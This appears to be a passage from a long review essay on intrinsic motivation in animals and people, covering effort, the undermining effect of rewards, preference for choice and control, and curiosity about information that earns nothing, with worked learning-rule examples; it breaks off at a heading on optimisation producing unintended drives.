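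Other researchers had trouble finding the effect. In 2007, Vasconcelos and colleagues reported six failed attempts, in which pigeons were mostly indifferent between the two colours. Zentall, who had worked on the original experiment, and Singer replied that the preference may need long training after the birds have mastered the task. That could be right, but then a negative result is hard to interpret unless researchers specify beforehand how much training is enough. *Macphail (1987) Revisited*, a later review by researchers who study the effect, still lists a preference for hard-won rewards among the biases that pigeons share with people.

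Evidence from other animals does not depend on this procedure. Inzlicht and colleagues cite experiments in which rats valued food more after high effort, and similar findings in starlings and locusts. Locusts are unlikely to do this to justify their past effort to themselves, which is how social psychologists usually explain the same tendency in people.

Contrast alone may not explain why people value rewards more after effort. *Effort produces after-effects costly for others but valued for self* found that effort increased people's response to rewards they had earned for themselves, but rewards earned for someone else stayed devalued before, during and after the work. If relief at stopping were the only cause, the response to both kinds of reward should have increased. The researchers suggest that people justify the effort they spend on themselves, and that they may resent working hard for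 someone else's gain.

Kraus and colleagues argued that relief did not explain the smiles in their experiment. Their evidence was that, in the group paid for effort, people whose smiling muscle was more active overall after hard problems also said they liked those problems more. But the link was not significant from one problem to the next within the same person, so the result does not rule out relief.

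### When payment reduces engagement

Rewarding people for an activity can also make it less attractive to them. In 1971, Edward Deci gave students puzzles in three sessions and paid one group for each puzzle they solved in the second session. Once the payment stopped, this group spent less of their free time on the puzzles than students who were never paid. In 1973, Lepper, Greene and Nisbett promised some nursery-school children a certificate for drawing. One or two weeks later, those children spent about half as much of their free time drawing as children who had received no certificate or an unexpected one.

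Both experiments used activities that people already liked. According to *When Do Financial Incentives Reduce Intrinsic Motivation?*, the drawing experiment included only about half of the children, those who had shown the most interest beforehand. Psychologists call the result the undermining effect. A common explanation, described in *Studying Motivation in ADHD*, is that people who are paid for something they enjoy come to see the pay as their reason for doing it, and they lose that reason when the pay stops.

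Deci, Koestner and Ryan combined 128 studies in 1999. The table gives their average effects in standard deviations. Negative numbers mean that reward reduced later interest.

| Reward | Later free choice of the activity | Rated interest |
|---|---|---|
| Praise | +0.33 | +0.31 |
| Payment for taking part | −0.40 | −0.15 |
| Payment for finishing | −0.36 | −0.17 |
| Payment for doing well | −0.28 | No clear effect |

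According to the summary of the analysis in *How to deal with the unmotivated medical student in small group sessions?*, neither unexpected rewards nor rewards that people received regardless of what they did made a difference. Tangible rewards harmed children's interest more than students'.

Eisenberger was among the critics of this research. In 1996, he and Judy Cameron argued that the harm from reward was limited and easy to avoid. Cameron, Banko and Pierce published a rival meta-analysis in 2001 that separated dull tasks from interesting ones. Rewarding people for dull tasks made them more likely to choose those tasks freely later. In interesting tasks, reward did harm mainly when it was tangible, promised in advance and only loosely tied to performance. The two sides still differ over pay for performance, and *The effect of choice and reward on motivation and performance* describes that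 debate as longstanding.

The narrow range of people and tasks also limits what we can conclude from the averages. Almost all the experiments used simple activities such as puzzles and drawing, often with young children. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* cites a review of 65 data sets from people with intellectual and developmental disabilities, in which the average effect was indistinguishable from zero.

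Undermining and learned industriousness can both be real, because researchers test for them in different ways. Deci offered people the same puzzles after the pay had stopped, whereas Clay and colleagues switched from a memory task to arithmetic. They switched because pay might have made the memory task less appealing even while it made effort more attractive. A person might be less willing to do a puzzle without pay after being paid for it, but more willing to try a different hard problem. An experiment could check this by paying for effort on an enjoyable puzzle, then offering both that puzzle and an unfamiliar task without pay.

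People's beliefs about what a reward is for may also matter. A promised certificate for drawing gives a child an obvious outside reason to draw. Clay's participants knew that they would earn money after each round but not why the amounts varied, so they had less reason to feel controlled by it. According to *Reward Salience and Choice in a Controlling Context*, undermining theories predict harm from rewards because people feel controlled by them, whereas reinforcement theories predict that rewards add to other motives.

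The children's loss of interest in drawing was still visible a week or more after the reward, whereas Clay and colleagues followed their participants for only 20 minutes. Clay and colleagues suggest that years of reward for effort could turn a brief preference into a stable trait. Their laboratory group reported a slightly greater desire for achievement after 15 minutes of paid effort, but the two online experiments using the same questions found no difference.

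## The preference for choice and control in animals and people

Payment can put people off a puzzle, possibly because it makes them feel controlled. This explanation assumes that people care about control, which can mean several things. They may like having options, such as two dishes on a menu instead of one. They may want to make the decision themselves, like a traveller who won't let a companion order the meal. Or they may enjoy making something happen, like a child flicking a light on and off. Many experiments on choice don't separate these motives, so a preference for choosing may reflect any of them.

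### One key or two

*Freedom and knowledge* (Catania, 1975) tested whether pigeons prefer having options. Each pigeon faced two white keys, and pecking either could open a second stage after an unpredictable wait. One white key led to two lit keys, the other to only one. All the lit keys gave food on the same schedule, so having two brought no extra food. The pigeons still pecked more at the white key that led to two lit keys.

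Catania repeatedly swapped the sides to rule out a preference for the left or the right. *Choosing to Choose* (Goldsmith, 2013) reports that the three pigeons' pecking shifted as predicted after 20 of 21 swaps. Goldsmith repeated the experiment with six hens and found the predicted shift after 38 of 42 swaps. The shifts were often small, with each hen's share of pecks on the left key changing by an average of between 2 and 13 percentage points. The hens also made little use of the choice they had worked for, pecking almost entirely at one of the two lit keys.

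Part of the hens' preference may have come from food. They could open one second stage more often than the other and so get more food from that side. When Goldsmith changed the procedure to even this out, the preference was weaker.

Two lit keys also give a bird more to look at than one. *Preference for Free Choice Over Forced Choice in Pigeons* (Catania and Sagvolden, 1980) removed this difference by lighting four keys in both stages. Only the green keys gave food. One stage had three green keys and one red, while the other had one green and three red. The pigeons still preferred the stage with more green keys. But novelty can outweigh this preference. In another experiment, pigeons that had recently had only two-key stages soon came to prefer a stage with one key.

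Catania and Sagvolden suggested two possible origins for the preference. A pigeon may learn that whatever it wants at the moment is more often available when there are several options. Or natural selection may have favoured birds that liked options. In both cases, having options would usually have been useful, although it gave the pigeons no advantage in the experiment.

### Monkeys that choose the order of their tasks

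An animal may prefer to choose only because choosing gets it something better. Perdue, Evans and colleagues (2014), in *Do monkeys choose to choose?*, tried to remove this advantage. Six capuchin and five rhesus monkeys worked through sets of four computer tasks, such as chasing a moving circle with a cursor, and earned a food pellet for each success. Before each set, the monkey selected one of two icons. One icon let the monkey choose the order of the tasks, and the other made the computer repeat the order the monkey had last chosen. The work and the chance of food were the same either way.

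The monkeys showed no clear preference for choosing. Capuchins selected the icon for choosing in 53.5 per cent of sets and rhesus monkeys in 51.9 per cent, and no individual differed reliably from chance. Five of the monkeys still showed no preference over hundreds more sets with a single pair of icons. Perdue and colleagues suspected that the monkeys saw both icons simply as start buttons.

With enough experience of the icons, all the monkeys came to prefer choosing an order to being given a random one. They may have preferred choosing only because it got them a better order. Later, some of the monkeys also preferred choosing to being given their own last order again, though less strongly. By then, choosing had often led to an order they liked better than a random one, so the act of choosing may have become attractive by association. Choosing again could also have been slightly useful, because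 a monkey might no longer have wanted the order it chose last time.

### What people will give up for a choice

*Intrinsic motivation for choice varies with individual risk attitudes* (Munuera, Ribes Agost and colleagues, 2023) measured how much reward people will give up for the chance to choose. On each trial, participants picked either a "free" stage, where they chose between two abstract images, or a "forced" stage, where they had to take the image the computer selected. Each image paid money with a fixed probability, which participants had learned from practice.

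In the first experiment, with 58 people, the better free image gave a reward as often as the forced one, and participants picked the free stage in 64 per cent of trials. In some blocks, the forced image and one free image always gave a reward, and the other free image never did. Picking the free stage could then only lead to mistakes. People got a reward on 98.9 per cent of trials after picking it, instead of every trial, but they still picked it 66 per cent of the time. Curiosity about the odds can't easily explain this, because there was nothing left to learn in those blocks.

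The second experiment made choosing more expensive for another 36 people. The better free image always paid 75 per cent of the time.

| How often the forced image paid | How often people picked the free stage |
|---|---|
| 75% | 68% |
| 85% | 49% |
| 95% | 39% |

The researchers estimated that the average person would have no preference between the free and forced stages when the forced image gave a reward 88 per cent of the time, about 17 per cent more often than the better free image. Even when the forced image gave a reward 95 per cent of the time, 32 of the 36 people sometimes picked the free stage, which lowered their chance of a reward by at least 20 percentage points each time. Some of these picks may have come from lapses or a wish for variety. But misjudged odds probably don't explain the overall preference for the free stage, because people's estimates were fairly accurate and no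 more optimistic for the free images than for the forced one.

An earlier experiment also suggests that people will accept some loss to have a choice. Goldsmith reports that in a 1997 study by Suzuki, people earning points that they could exchange for money preferred having a choice when it paid at least as well as having none. When it paid less, they showed no preference, so they still gave up some points to choose.

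### Keeping the decision for oneself

Anyone who picked the free stage got both a set of options and the right to choose among them, so the 17 per cent reflects the value of both together. People don't always want both. *Born to Choose* (Leotti, Iyengar and Ochsner, 2010) cites a survey of 823 people about health care, in which 95.6 per cent rated having choices as extremely important but only 30.3 per cent said the same about making them.

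Economists can isolate the wish to decide by letting people delegate decisions to someone else. In *The Intrinsic Value of Choice* (2017), Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot gave people a simple task with money at stake and let them make each decision themselves or delegate it. Participants delegated less often than they should have to earn the most money. Overconfidence could not explain this, because the researchers asked participants how well they expected to do and accounted for their answers. Participants delegated too little both when they could win money and when they could lose it, and they seemed to know that this was costing them money.

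In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (2014), Bartling, Fehr and Herz measured in money how much people value the right to decide. One participant, the principal, could either choose a project and how much effort to put into it, or delegate both decisions to another participant. The principal stated the lowest effort from the other participant that would make delegating acceptable. At that level, the principal should find deciding and delegating equally attractive. Each option amounts to a gamble over money, so the researchers later offered the principal the same two gambles with no decision attached and asked how much money each was worth.

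Suppose a principal values the delegation gamble at 110 and the gamble from deciding at 100, but found the two equally attractive when the second came with the right to decide. That right must have been worth 10 to the principal. Risk aversion can't explain the difference, because the same person values both gambles. Most principals placed a positive value on the right to decide. Some of that value may come from not wanting to be in another person's power, a different motive from enjoying the decision.

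### Making things happen

In 1967, the zoologist Lee Kavanau described captive white-footed mice that could work switches to change the lighting and to start or stop a motor-driven running wheel. The mice tended to reverse changes that the experimenter imposed, even when they chose the same setting for themselves at other times. Simply liking or disliking a moving wheel can't explain why a mouse would stop the wheel after the experimenter starts it and later start it again.

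The mice may have disliked surprises. A change that an animal did not cause could signal danger, and reversing it restores familiar conditions. An experimenter could test this by sounding a tone a few seconds before each change, once the mice had learned what the tone meant. If they reversed these changes as often as they reversed changes without a tone, surprise would be a poor explanation.

Human infants also react to losing control. Leotti and colleagues describe an experiment in which four-month-olds had learned that their own action brought a reward. The infants became upset when the rewards stopped depending on what they did, even if the rewards kept coming. For adults, an immediate sight or sound after a key press can be enough to make them respond faster and more often. Eitam, Karsh and others have reported this in experiments since 2013, the latest in 2025.

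Other experiments show that control is good for animals, but they don't prove that animals seek it for its own sake. Rodents that can escape electric shocks show less stress than those that can't, but control is clearly useful there because it lets them end the shock. Leotti and colleagues also note that captive animals pace less and have lower levels of a stress hormone when they can enter an extra part of their enclosure, but the extra space may explain this equally well.

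A third experiment by Munuera and colleagues weakened the link between what participants selected and what resulted. After a forced trial, participants became less likely to pick the free stage, as expected if they valued choice for the control it gave them. But those who had just picked the free stage remained very willing to pick it again, and then tended to repeat their previous selection whether or not it had been rewarded. The researchers suggest that they were trying to make up for the loss of control.

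### What brain scans can show

Leotti and Delgado (2011), in *The Inherent Reward of Choice*, scanned people's brains while they looked at cues that signaled whether they were about to get a choice. Participants said they liked the cues for choice more than the cues for no choice. While they waited to choose, activity rose in a brain network that includes the striatum, a region that helps people learn from rewards.

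The response came before any choice or payment, so relief or pleasure at winning can't have produced it. But the scans can't show where the value of choice came from. The striatum also responds to cues that have often preceded food or money, and to striking events that people find neither good nor bad. The result could therefore reflect either a built-in liking for choice or one learned through earlier rewards.

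Later results were mixed. Leotti and Delgado (2014), in *The Value of Exercising Control Over Monetary Gains and Losses*, again found that people preferred cues that signalled a choice when they could win money, but showed no preference when they could lose it. *The Neurobiology of Personal Control During Reward Learning* reports no overall difference in brain activity between cues that signalled a choice and cues that signalled none, although people who scored higher on a measure of autonomy responded more to choice in part of the striatum.

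### How learning can make choice attractive

A person could come to prefer choosing without any separate drive for control. *A Reinforcement Learning Mechanism Responsible for the Valuation of Free Choice* (Cockburn, Collins and Frank, 2014) proposes that the brain learns more strongly from good outcomes when they follow a free choice, so the options people choose for themselves come to seem better than they are.

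In an experiment described by Brown University (2014), 80 people learned which Japanese characters tended to win or lose points, with the chance of winning ranging from 20 to 80 per cent. They chose freely among some characters and had to take others. Niv, Langdon and Radulescu (2015), in *A free-choice premium in the basal ganglia*, explain that the researchers copied each free choice in a forced trial with a matching character, so both sets gave the same wins and losses. When participants later chose between matching characters, they preferred the ones they had chosen freely, but only among characters that won more often than they lost.

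A simple learning rule shows how such a bias could develop:

value ← value + learning rate × prediction error

The prediction error is the reward minus the value the person expected. Suppose a win is worth 1, anything else is worth 0, and a free option and a forced option both start with an expected value of 0.5. The learning rate is 0.2, but it doubles to 0.4 when a free choice turns out better than expected. After a first win on each option, the prediction error is 0.5, so the forced option's value rises by 0.1 and the free option's by 0.2.

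| Outcome | Value of the forced option | Value of the free option |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Win | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| No win | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| Win | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| No win | 0.47 | 0.59 |

Both options won twice in four trials, but the freely chosen one now seems better. More experience would not remove the gap. If an option wins with probability p, the value V of a free option settles where the average upward and downward adjustments cancel out:

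p × 0.4 × (1 − V) = (1 − p) × 0.2 × V

This gives V = 2p / (1 + p). An option rewarded half the time reaches an average value of about 0.67, while an equally rewarded forced option stays near 0.5.

In reinforcement learning, the value of an option also spreads to the situations that lead to it. A cue that lets a person choose among overvalued options therefore becomes overvalued too, so the person starts to seek out choices. By this rule, a free image that is rewarded 75 per cent of the time would seem as good as a forced one that is rewarded about 86 per cent of the time. Munuera and colleagues found a similar figure of 88 per cent, but the match depends on the doubled learning rate, which is only an illustration.

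### Problems for the learning account

The simple rule doesn't fit all the results. It would raise the value of a character that wins only 20 per cent of the time to about 0.33, but people showed no bias towards losing characters. Cockburn and colleagues used a more elaborate model, which predicts no such bias. In their model, one part of the brain detects when an action is worth choosing and strengthens the dopamine signal that follows an unexpected reward. This would help the brain give credit to the action that earned the reward, and the preference for choice would be a by-product.

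People also preferred the free stage in Munuera's trials with guaranteed rewards, which is harder to explain. When a free image and a forced image are both rewarded every time, both values approach 1 and the gap between them disappears. To explain individual preferences across levels of risk, the researchers had to add extra value in their models to rewards that people obtained through choice.

Niv and colleagues suggest that Cockburn's results may instead arise because people pay more attention when they have to choose than when they follow instructions. Attention could strengthen learning from losses as well as from wins. In the simple rule, raising both learning rates equally would make values change faster without making free options seem better on average. *My choice, my actions* (2024) reports that freedom of choice increases the brain's response to both good and bad feedback, which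 fits the attention account. But according to *We prefer good news when it validates our own choices*, an École normale supérieure account of a 2020 study by Chambon and colleagues, good news counts for more after a person's own choice, which is the imbalance Cockburn's mechanism requires.

A preference for choice could also come from comparing uncertain estimates. Suppose two options are each worth 0.5, but a person's estimate of each is equally likely to be 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low. The higher of the two estimates will be 0.6 three times in four and 0.4 otherwise, which averages 0.55. Someone who values a choice by the higher estimate will therefore tend to rate it above a single option worth 0.5. Munuera and colleagues point out that Q-learning, a common method for training artificial agents, has this bias. The bias should shrink when one option is clearly better, but their participants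 liked choice just as much in that case.

### Is the need for control innate?

Leotti, Iyengar and Ochsner argue that people are born with a desire for control, which evolved because it helps them survive. They point to the infants' distress, the preference for choice in animals and the stress that restraint causes. They think experience and culture can change how much people want control and what they want to control.

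The infant evidence shows that the reaction appears early, but four-month-olds have had time to learn that crying brings milk. The experiment also taught them that their actions brought rewards. Choosing and acting precede rewards throughout life, so they could become secondary reinforcers, which according to *On the origin of the reward function* can guide decisions as rewards do. It is hardly possible to test whether choosing and acting lose their value without reward, because nobody can stop a person's choices from leading to rewards in everyday life.

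Inborn and learned causes can also work together. *A Reward-Based Framework of Perceived Control* proposes that choice has some value from the start and that prediction errors after successful actions add to that value. In Cockburn's theory, however, the learning mechanism could have evolved without any inborn desire for control, so a newborn would have no preference for choosing until some of its choices had turned out well.

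Evidence about losses might help to decide between these theories, but it conflicts. If people have a general need for control, they should want choice when they face losses as well as gains. Leotti and Delgado found no preference for choice when people faced losses, whereas Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues found that people kept too many decisions for themselves with both gains and losses. The results may differ because the first experiment measured how much people liked a cue and the second measured whether they would give up a decision.

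### When people would rather not choose

People can find a large selection attractive and still fail to choose from it. Iyengar and Lepper (2000) found that people were more likely to buy a jam when they could select from six than from 24 or more. Those who chose from the smaller selection were also more satisfied. Monkeys may not share this difficulty. Englund and Beran (2022) found no sign of it in rhesus or capuchin monkeys doing a computer task.

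Fear of a bad outcome also puts people off choosing. In Munuera's modelling, 28 per cent of participants gave weight to the worst result a free choice could bring, and their preference for choice fell as the risk rose. Leotti and colleagues suggest that people avoid hard decisions because they expect to regret them or be blamed for them. Bartling and Fischbacher tested the role of blame in *Shifting the Blame* (2012), where participants could divide money fairly or unfairly, or let someone else decide. When a delegate made an unfair choice, the people who lost out directed much of their punishment at the delegate. The chance to avoid punishment gave participants a strong reason to delegate.

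Pigeons sometimes prefer to have no choice. Goldsmith describes a 1981 experiment by Hayes and colleagues in which one key led to a choice between a short immediate meal and a longer delayed one, and the other key led only to the delayed meal. Pigeons preferred to have the choice when the immediate meal was long enough. As it got shorter, they began to favour the key that led only to the delayed meal.

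Leotti and colleagues argue that people who decline to choose are still exercising control, because they decided to abstain. But if both choosing and declining can satisfy a need for control, the need doesn't predict which one a person will do.

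## Curiosity about information that earns nothing

Animals usually need information to control what happens to them, but they also seek it when they control nothing. Harlow described monkeys in 1950 that solved puzzles without getting food for it, and Ajuwon, Monteiro and colleagues note in *To know or not to know?* (2024) that monkeys have kept opening such puzzles over many days. In 1953, Robert Butler shut rhesus monkeys in a covered box with a window. They learned to open the window by pushing the card of the right colour, although all they got was a short look at the room outside.

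These monkeys may have worked for reasons other than curiosity. A view of the room could show a monkey that someone was coming with food, and a puzzle might have something inside. A caged monkey may also prefer any activity to none. To rule out these explanations, experimenters needed information that a subject might want but could not use.

### News that changes nothing

In the modern design, the subject picks one of two options that lead to a reward with the same probability after the same short wait. One option shows immediately whether the reward is coming. The other shows a meaningless signal, so the subject finds out only when the wait ends.

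Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka (2009), in *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal preference for advance information about upcoming rewards*, let two rhesus macaques choose whether to find out early how much water they would get. A monkey looked at one of two coloured targets, then waited a little over two seconds for a large or small drink, each equally likely. After one colour, a cross meant a large drink and a wave pattern meant a small one. After the other colour, the shapes appeared at random, regardless of the drink's size.

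For one monkey, the two drinks were 0.88 and 0.04 millilitres, so both colours gave an average of 0.46 millilitres. An agent that cared only about water would have no reason to prefer either colour. Yet after a few days of training, one monkey chose the informative colour about 80 per cent of the time and the other chose it almost always.

A monkey that expects a large drink might get its mouth ready and enjoy the water more. To test whether this explained the monkeys' choices, the researchers added a second signal 1.5 seconds before the water, which revealed the size of the drink whichever colour the monkey had chosen. The monkeys could now prepare equally well either way, but they still chose to find out sooner. When the researchers swapped the meanings of the colours, the monkeys changed their choices to match.

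The researchers also recorded 47 midbrain neurons that they took to be dopamine neurons. Dopamine neurons fire faster when things turn out better than expected and slow down when they turn out worse. The recorded neurons responded this way to news about water and also to the prospect of getting news. They fired faster when the informative target appeared and slowed down when only the uninformative one was available, even though both led to the same amount of water on average. The difference was larger in the monkey with the stronger preference.

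The neurons therefore responded to the prospect of information much as they did to the prospect of water. But the recordings, like the brain scans of people waiting to choose, don't show whether this value was built in or learned by association.

### What animals give up to know

Blanchard, Hayden and Bromberg-Martin measured the strength of this preference in 2015. According to the University of Rochester, their monkeys chose between gambles for water or juice. They picked the gamble that revealed its result immediately even when its prize was up to 25 per cent smaller. They were also more eager to know the result when the stakes were higher.

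Jennifer Bussell and colleagues reported in July 2026 that mice, too, will give up water for information. *Wouldn't you like to know?* (Thau, 2026) describes the experiment. Thirsty mice could poke their noses into either of two ports with the same chance of water, and at one port the smell showed whether water was coming. The mice chose that port 78 per cent of the time, and still preferred it when it gave 4 to 6 microlitres less water.

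Information may have saved these mice some pointless licking by letting them learn early that no water was coming. At the informative port, they waited for the smell before licking the spout, whereas at the other port they started licking at once. Saved effort could explain the whole preference only if it were worth several microlitres of water to a thirsty animal.

Birds accept much larger losses. *On the value of advanced information about delayed rewards* describes the usual test, in which the informative option brings food on 20 per cent of trials and the uninformative one on 50 per cent. Pigeons and starlings still prefer the informative option, and Ajuwon and colleagues report that they do so even when it is only a fifth as profitable. Rats stop preferring information when choosing it greatly reduces their reward. Goldfish showed no preference for it, although they had learned what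 each option led to.

In a lottery experiment, people paid much less for early news of the results. They gave up an average of 2.87 per cent of their available winnings for it, according to *Intrinsic Valuation of Information in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, and chose it less often as its price rose.

### Enjoying good news

The animals may have wanted good news rather than information. Someone who learns early that they have won can enjoy looking forward to the prize while they wait, which economists call savouring.

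Savouring does not always make early news attractive. Suppose a person has a 50% chance of winning a prize and would get 4 units of enjoyment from waiting for a certain win. If enjoyment is proportional to the odds, waiting without news brings 2 units. Early news brings 4 units half the time and none the other half, which also averages 2. The person gains from early news only if good news adds enjoyment of its own. If the surprise raises the enjoyment of a certain win to 6 units, early news brings an average of 3.

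*The value of what's to come* proposes such a link between prediction errors and the enjoyment of anticipation, and reports activity in three brain regions that fits it. In a similar, older theory of conditioning, a signal for a large reward becomes attractive by association, while a signal for a small reward or none does little to deter the animal. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka acknowledge that their experiment can't distinguish this explanation from a wish to end uncertainty.

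An animal that wants only good news should not work for signals that can bring only bad news. Pigeons fit this prediction, according to Ajuwon and colleagues. Rats fit it less well, because they still preferred the informative option when no noticeable signal indicated that food was coming. Mice chose information more often when they had to wait longer for water, according to *Brain Cells Signaling the Value of Knowledge Discovered in Mice*, from Columbia's Zuckerman Institute. We would expect this whether mice savour the coming reward or dislike uncertainty, because a longer wait allows more time for either feeling.

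### Trivia, magic tricks and electric shocks

The answer to a trivia question is neither a win nor a loss, so savouring a coming reward can't explain why people want to know it. In *The wick in the candle of learning* (2009), Kang, Hsu and colleagues found that people were more willing to use tokens or wait for answers they were more curious about. According to the science magazine Nautilus, participants had 25 tokens for 50 questions, so using a token on one answer meant giving up another. Their choices show which answers they wanted most, but not how much they valued them compared with anything else. The waiting times, of 5 to 25 seconds, come closer to measuring that.

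Some people will even risk pain to satisfy their curiosity. In *The Pandora Effect*, Hsee and Ruan (2016) left students alone with pens, some of which gave an electric shock when clicked. They told 27 students which pens were electrified and another 27 only that some were (Scientific American, *Curiosity Is Not Intrinsically Good*). Students who didn't know which pens would shock them clicked 42 per cent of the pens, while those who knew clicked 14 per cent (Scientific American, *Why People Try Repulsive Things*). The researchers found the same pattern with the sound of fingernails on a chalkboard and with pictures of repulsive insects. People who acted to end their uncertainty reported feeling worse overall than people who had none (Chicago Booth, *Why Curiosity Gets the Better of Us*).

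In *Shared striatal activity in decisions to satisfy curiosity and hunger* (Lau, Ozono and colleagues, 2020), 32 participants who had gone without food watched magic tricks or saw pictures of food, then decided whether to gamble. Winning gave them a chance to see how the trick worked or to eat the food after the experiment, and they expected an electric shock if they lost. The more curious they were about a trick, the more likely they were to gamble. Desire for the food had a similar effect.

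In a follow-up with 29 people, Lau and colleagues tested whether curiosity made people too optimistic about winning, and found no sign that it changed their estimates of the odds. They then scanned the brains of 61 others, using trivia questions instead of magic tricks for about half of them. The striatum was more active when people accepted a gamble than when they rejected one, whether they were gambling for food or to satisfy their curiosity. In this group, though, desire for food was more closely linked to accepting the gamble than curiosity was.

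These experiments rule out usefulness less strictly than the lotteries do, because the secret of a magic trick might be useful in conversation next week, whereas news about a drink of water has no use once the drink arrives. The pen experiment makes it less likely that students were seeking useful information or good news, since they could avoid every shock by leaving the pens alone.

### What curiosity might track

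Kidd and Hayden (2015), in *The psychology and neuroscience of curiosity*, note that researchers have no widely agreed definition of curiosity. One way to make the idea more precise is to ask what makes one thing more interesting than another. Three candidates are novelty, uncertainty and learning progress.

A simple measure of novelty is 1/(1 + n), where n is the number of times a person has encountered something before. It falls with each encounter, whether or not the person has learned anything.

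Researchers often measure uncertainty by entropy, in bits:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the probability of each possible outcome, and the sum runs over all of them. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. If one side comes up 90 per cent of the time, the entropy falls to 0.47 bits.

Learning progress is how fast someone is improving, measured for example as their recent success rate minus their earlier one. The table compares four guessing games, each with two possible answers. The player has never tried the new game and has played each of the others 19 times.

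| Game | Success rate, earlier and recent | Novelty | Uncertainty | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | None yet | 1 | 1 bit | Unknown |
| Mastered | 100%, 100% | 0.05 | 0 bits | 0 |
| Half learned | 60%, 80% | 0.05 | 0.72 bits | 20 points |
| Coin toss | 50%, 50% | 0.05 | 1 bit | 0 |

Someone attracted to novelty would choose the new game. Someone attracted to uncertainty would like the coin toss just as much and could keep playing it forever, a problem that also affects artificial agents rewarded for prediction errors. Only someone attracted to learning progress would prefer the half-learned game to the coin toss, but they couldn't judge a game this way until they had tried it a few times.

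A drop in performance can also mean there is something to learn. If the rule of the mastered game changed, the player's success rate would fall, and simple learning progress would become negative just when the game became interesting again. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, propose ignoring the sign, so that getting worse counts as much as getting better.

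None of these measures fully captures curiosity about a particular question. Someone who wonders how a magic trick works wants the solution and loses interest after getting it. But rewarding a learner for reaching an interesting situation encourages it to go back there, as Ady, Günther and colleagues (2022) point out in *Prototyping three key properties of specific curiosity in computational reinforcement learning*.

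### Choosing among four games

*Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021) tested whether learning progress guides people's choices. The 382 participants played four online games, each with a different family of cartoon monsters. In each round, they guessed which of two foods a monster liked and then saw whether they were right. Three games followed a rule that players could learn, while the answers in the fourth were random. After 15 practice rounds of each game, participants chose which game to play in each of 250 rounds. Their pay was the same however they played.

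The researchers told one group to learn as much as possible about all four games for a test. The other group could play whatever they liked.

| What decided the monster's food | Share of rounds, free play | Share of rounds, test expected |
|---|---|---|
| One feature | 33% | 21% |
| One feature, with another as a distraction | 21% | 19% |
| Two features together | 22% | 23% |
| Chance | 23% | 37% |

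People in free play slightly preferred the easiest game, but still spent two-thirds of their time on the others. About three in ten mastered all three learnable games. Those who expected a test spent the most time on the random game, where they could learn nothing.

Ten and colleagues then tried to predict each person's choices from a score for each game:

score = a × success rate + b × learning progress

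They calculated the success rate over the person's last 15 rounds of the game, and learning progress as the change in that rate between the earlier and later parts of those rounds. The weights a and b varied from person to person. A negative a means the person preferred games they often got wrong, which are usually the games with high uncertainty when there are two possible answers. For more than 70 per cent of people in each group, this formula predicted choices better than success rate alone, learning progress alone or random choice.

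This is good evidence that people's choices are related to their progress, but weaker evidence that people generally seek progress. On a scale from −1 to 1, the weight on learning progress averaged only 0.08 in free play and 0.06 in the other group, and varied widely between people. Many people must have had a negative weight, meaning they tended to leave games in which they were improving.

Those who did follow their progress learned more. Among people whose choices depended mainly on learning progress, 64 per cent mastered all three learnable games, compared with 35 per cent of those who mainly chose games they often got wrong. The second group spent more time on the random game. But the researchers did not assign people to these strategies, so better learners may have been more likely to follow their progress.

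Novelty and learning progress may affect different decisions. Poli, Meyer and colleagues, in *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, found that adults were more likely to stay with an activity while they were making progress, but both novelty and expected progress influenced what they chose to try next. *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty* (2024) reports similar preferences in 102 four-year-olds, who chose activities that were newer and offered more progress.

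Uncertainty is a better explanation than learning progress for why monkeys want early news about water. Once they knew what the signals meant, they had nothing more to learn about the task, and the next drink was as unpredictable as the last, so learning progress can't explain their behaviour. Wanting to know a result and being interested in a learnable game may therefore have different causes, even though people call both curiosity.

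### Is curiosity just a useful habit?

Seeking information is usually useful in nature. The value of a particular piece of information would often be hard to work out in advance, so a general habit of seeking it could be an easier substitute. Lange and Kording (2025), in *Causality in the human niche*, argue that curiosity suits people to an open-ended world, where the possible actions and observations are practically unlimited.

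Ajuwon and colleagues describe a more specific version that Vasconcelos and colleagues developed for starlings. A bird that learns early that no food is coming can leave in the wild but has to wait in the laboratory, so a rule that normally brings more food brings less there.

Suppose a bird takes one second to find each feeding spot, and any food there appears ten seconds later. At informative spots, food comes 20 per cent of the time and the bird sees immediately whether to stay. It spends an average of 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 3 seconds on each, which gives 4 meals a minute. At uninformative spots, food comes half the time but the bird always has to wait, so it gets 2.7 meals a minute. If the bird can't leave early, it gets only 1.1 meals a minute at the informative spots.

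Under these assumptions, informative spots are better only when the bird can find a new spot in less than about 3.3 seconds. An experimenter could test whether birds care less about information when finding the next spot takes longer. The original starling model also failed to explain why rats forgo information when they must sacrifice a lot to get it.

Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka suggest that early news is also useful for learning. Animals learn faster from signals that predict a reward than from the reward alone, so they should look for places where such signals are common. Standard reinforcement-learning models of dopamine neurons also learn from these signals, but they assign no value to getting them, and one popular algorithm tends to avoid advance information.

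A starling that gave up food for information it knew it could not use would have a drive for information, even if the habit of looking exists because looking usually brings rewards. Experiments that offer useless information can't ensure that the animal knows it is useless.

Monkeys give up some water for information, but only a limited amount, and people seek less information when they have to give up more for it. This also suggests that looking for information is more flexible than an automatic habit. Having to give up more may affect whether people look for an answer without affecting how curious they are. *More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity*, a 2026 study, found that people were just as curious when they expected an answer to take more effort.

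If curiosity evolved to collect knowledge for later use, young animals should want information that earns them nothing more than old animals do, because they have longer to benefit from what they learn. Researchers know almost nothing about how this preference changes with age. Ajuwon and colleagues suggest studying cuttlefish, which live for only about two years and so could be followed throughout their lives.

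## Why optimization could produce drives its objective does not name

Natural selection favours animals that leave more offspring, but a starling doesn't dig through sand in order to reproduce. If searching, choosing and finding out became attractive because they usually helped animals reproduce, then selection produced drives that differ from its objective. Several theories explain why an optimizer might produce such drives, though some of their assumptions fit animals better than they fit trained machines.

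### Choosing a reward for a limited learner

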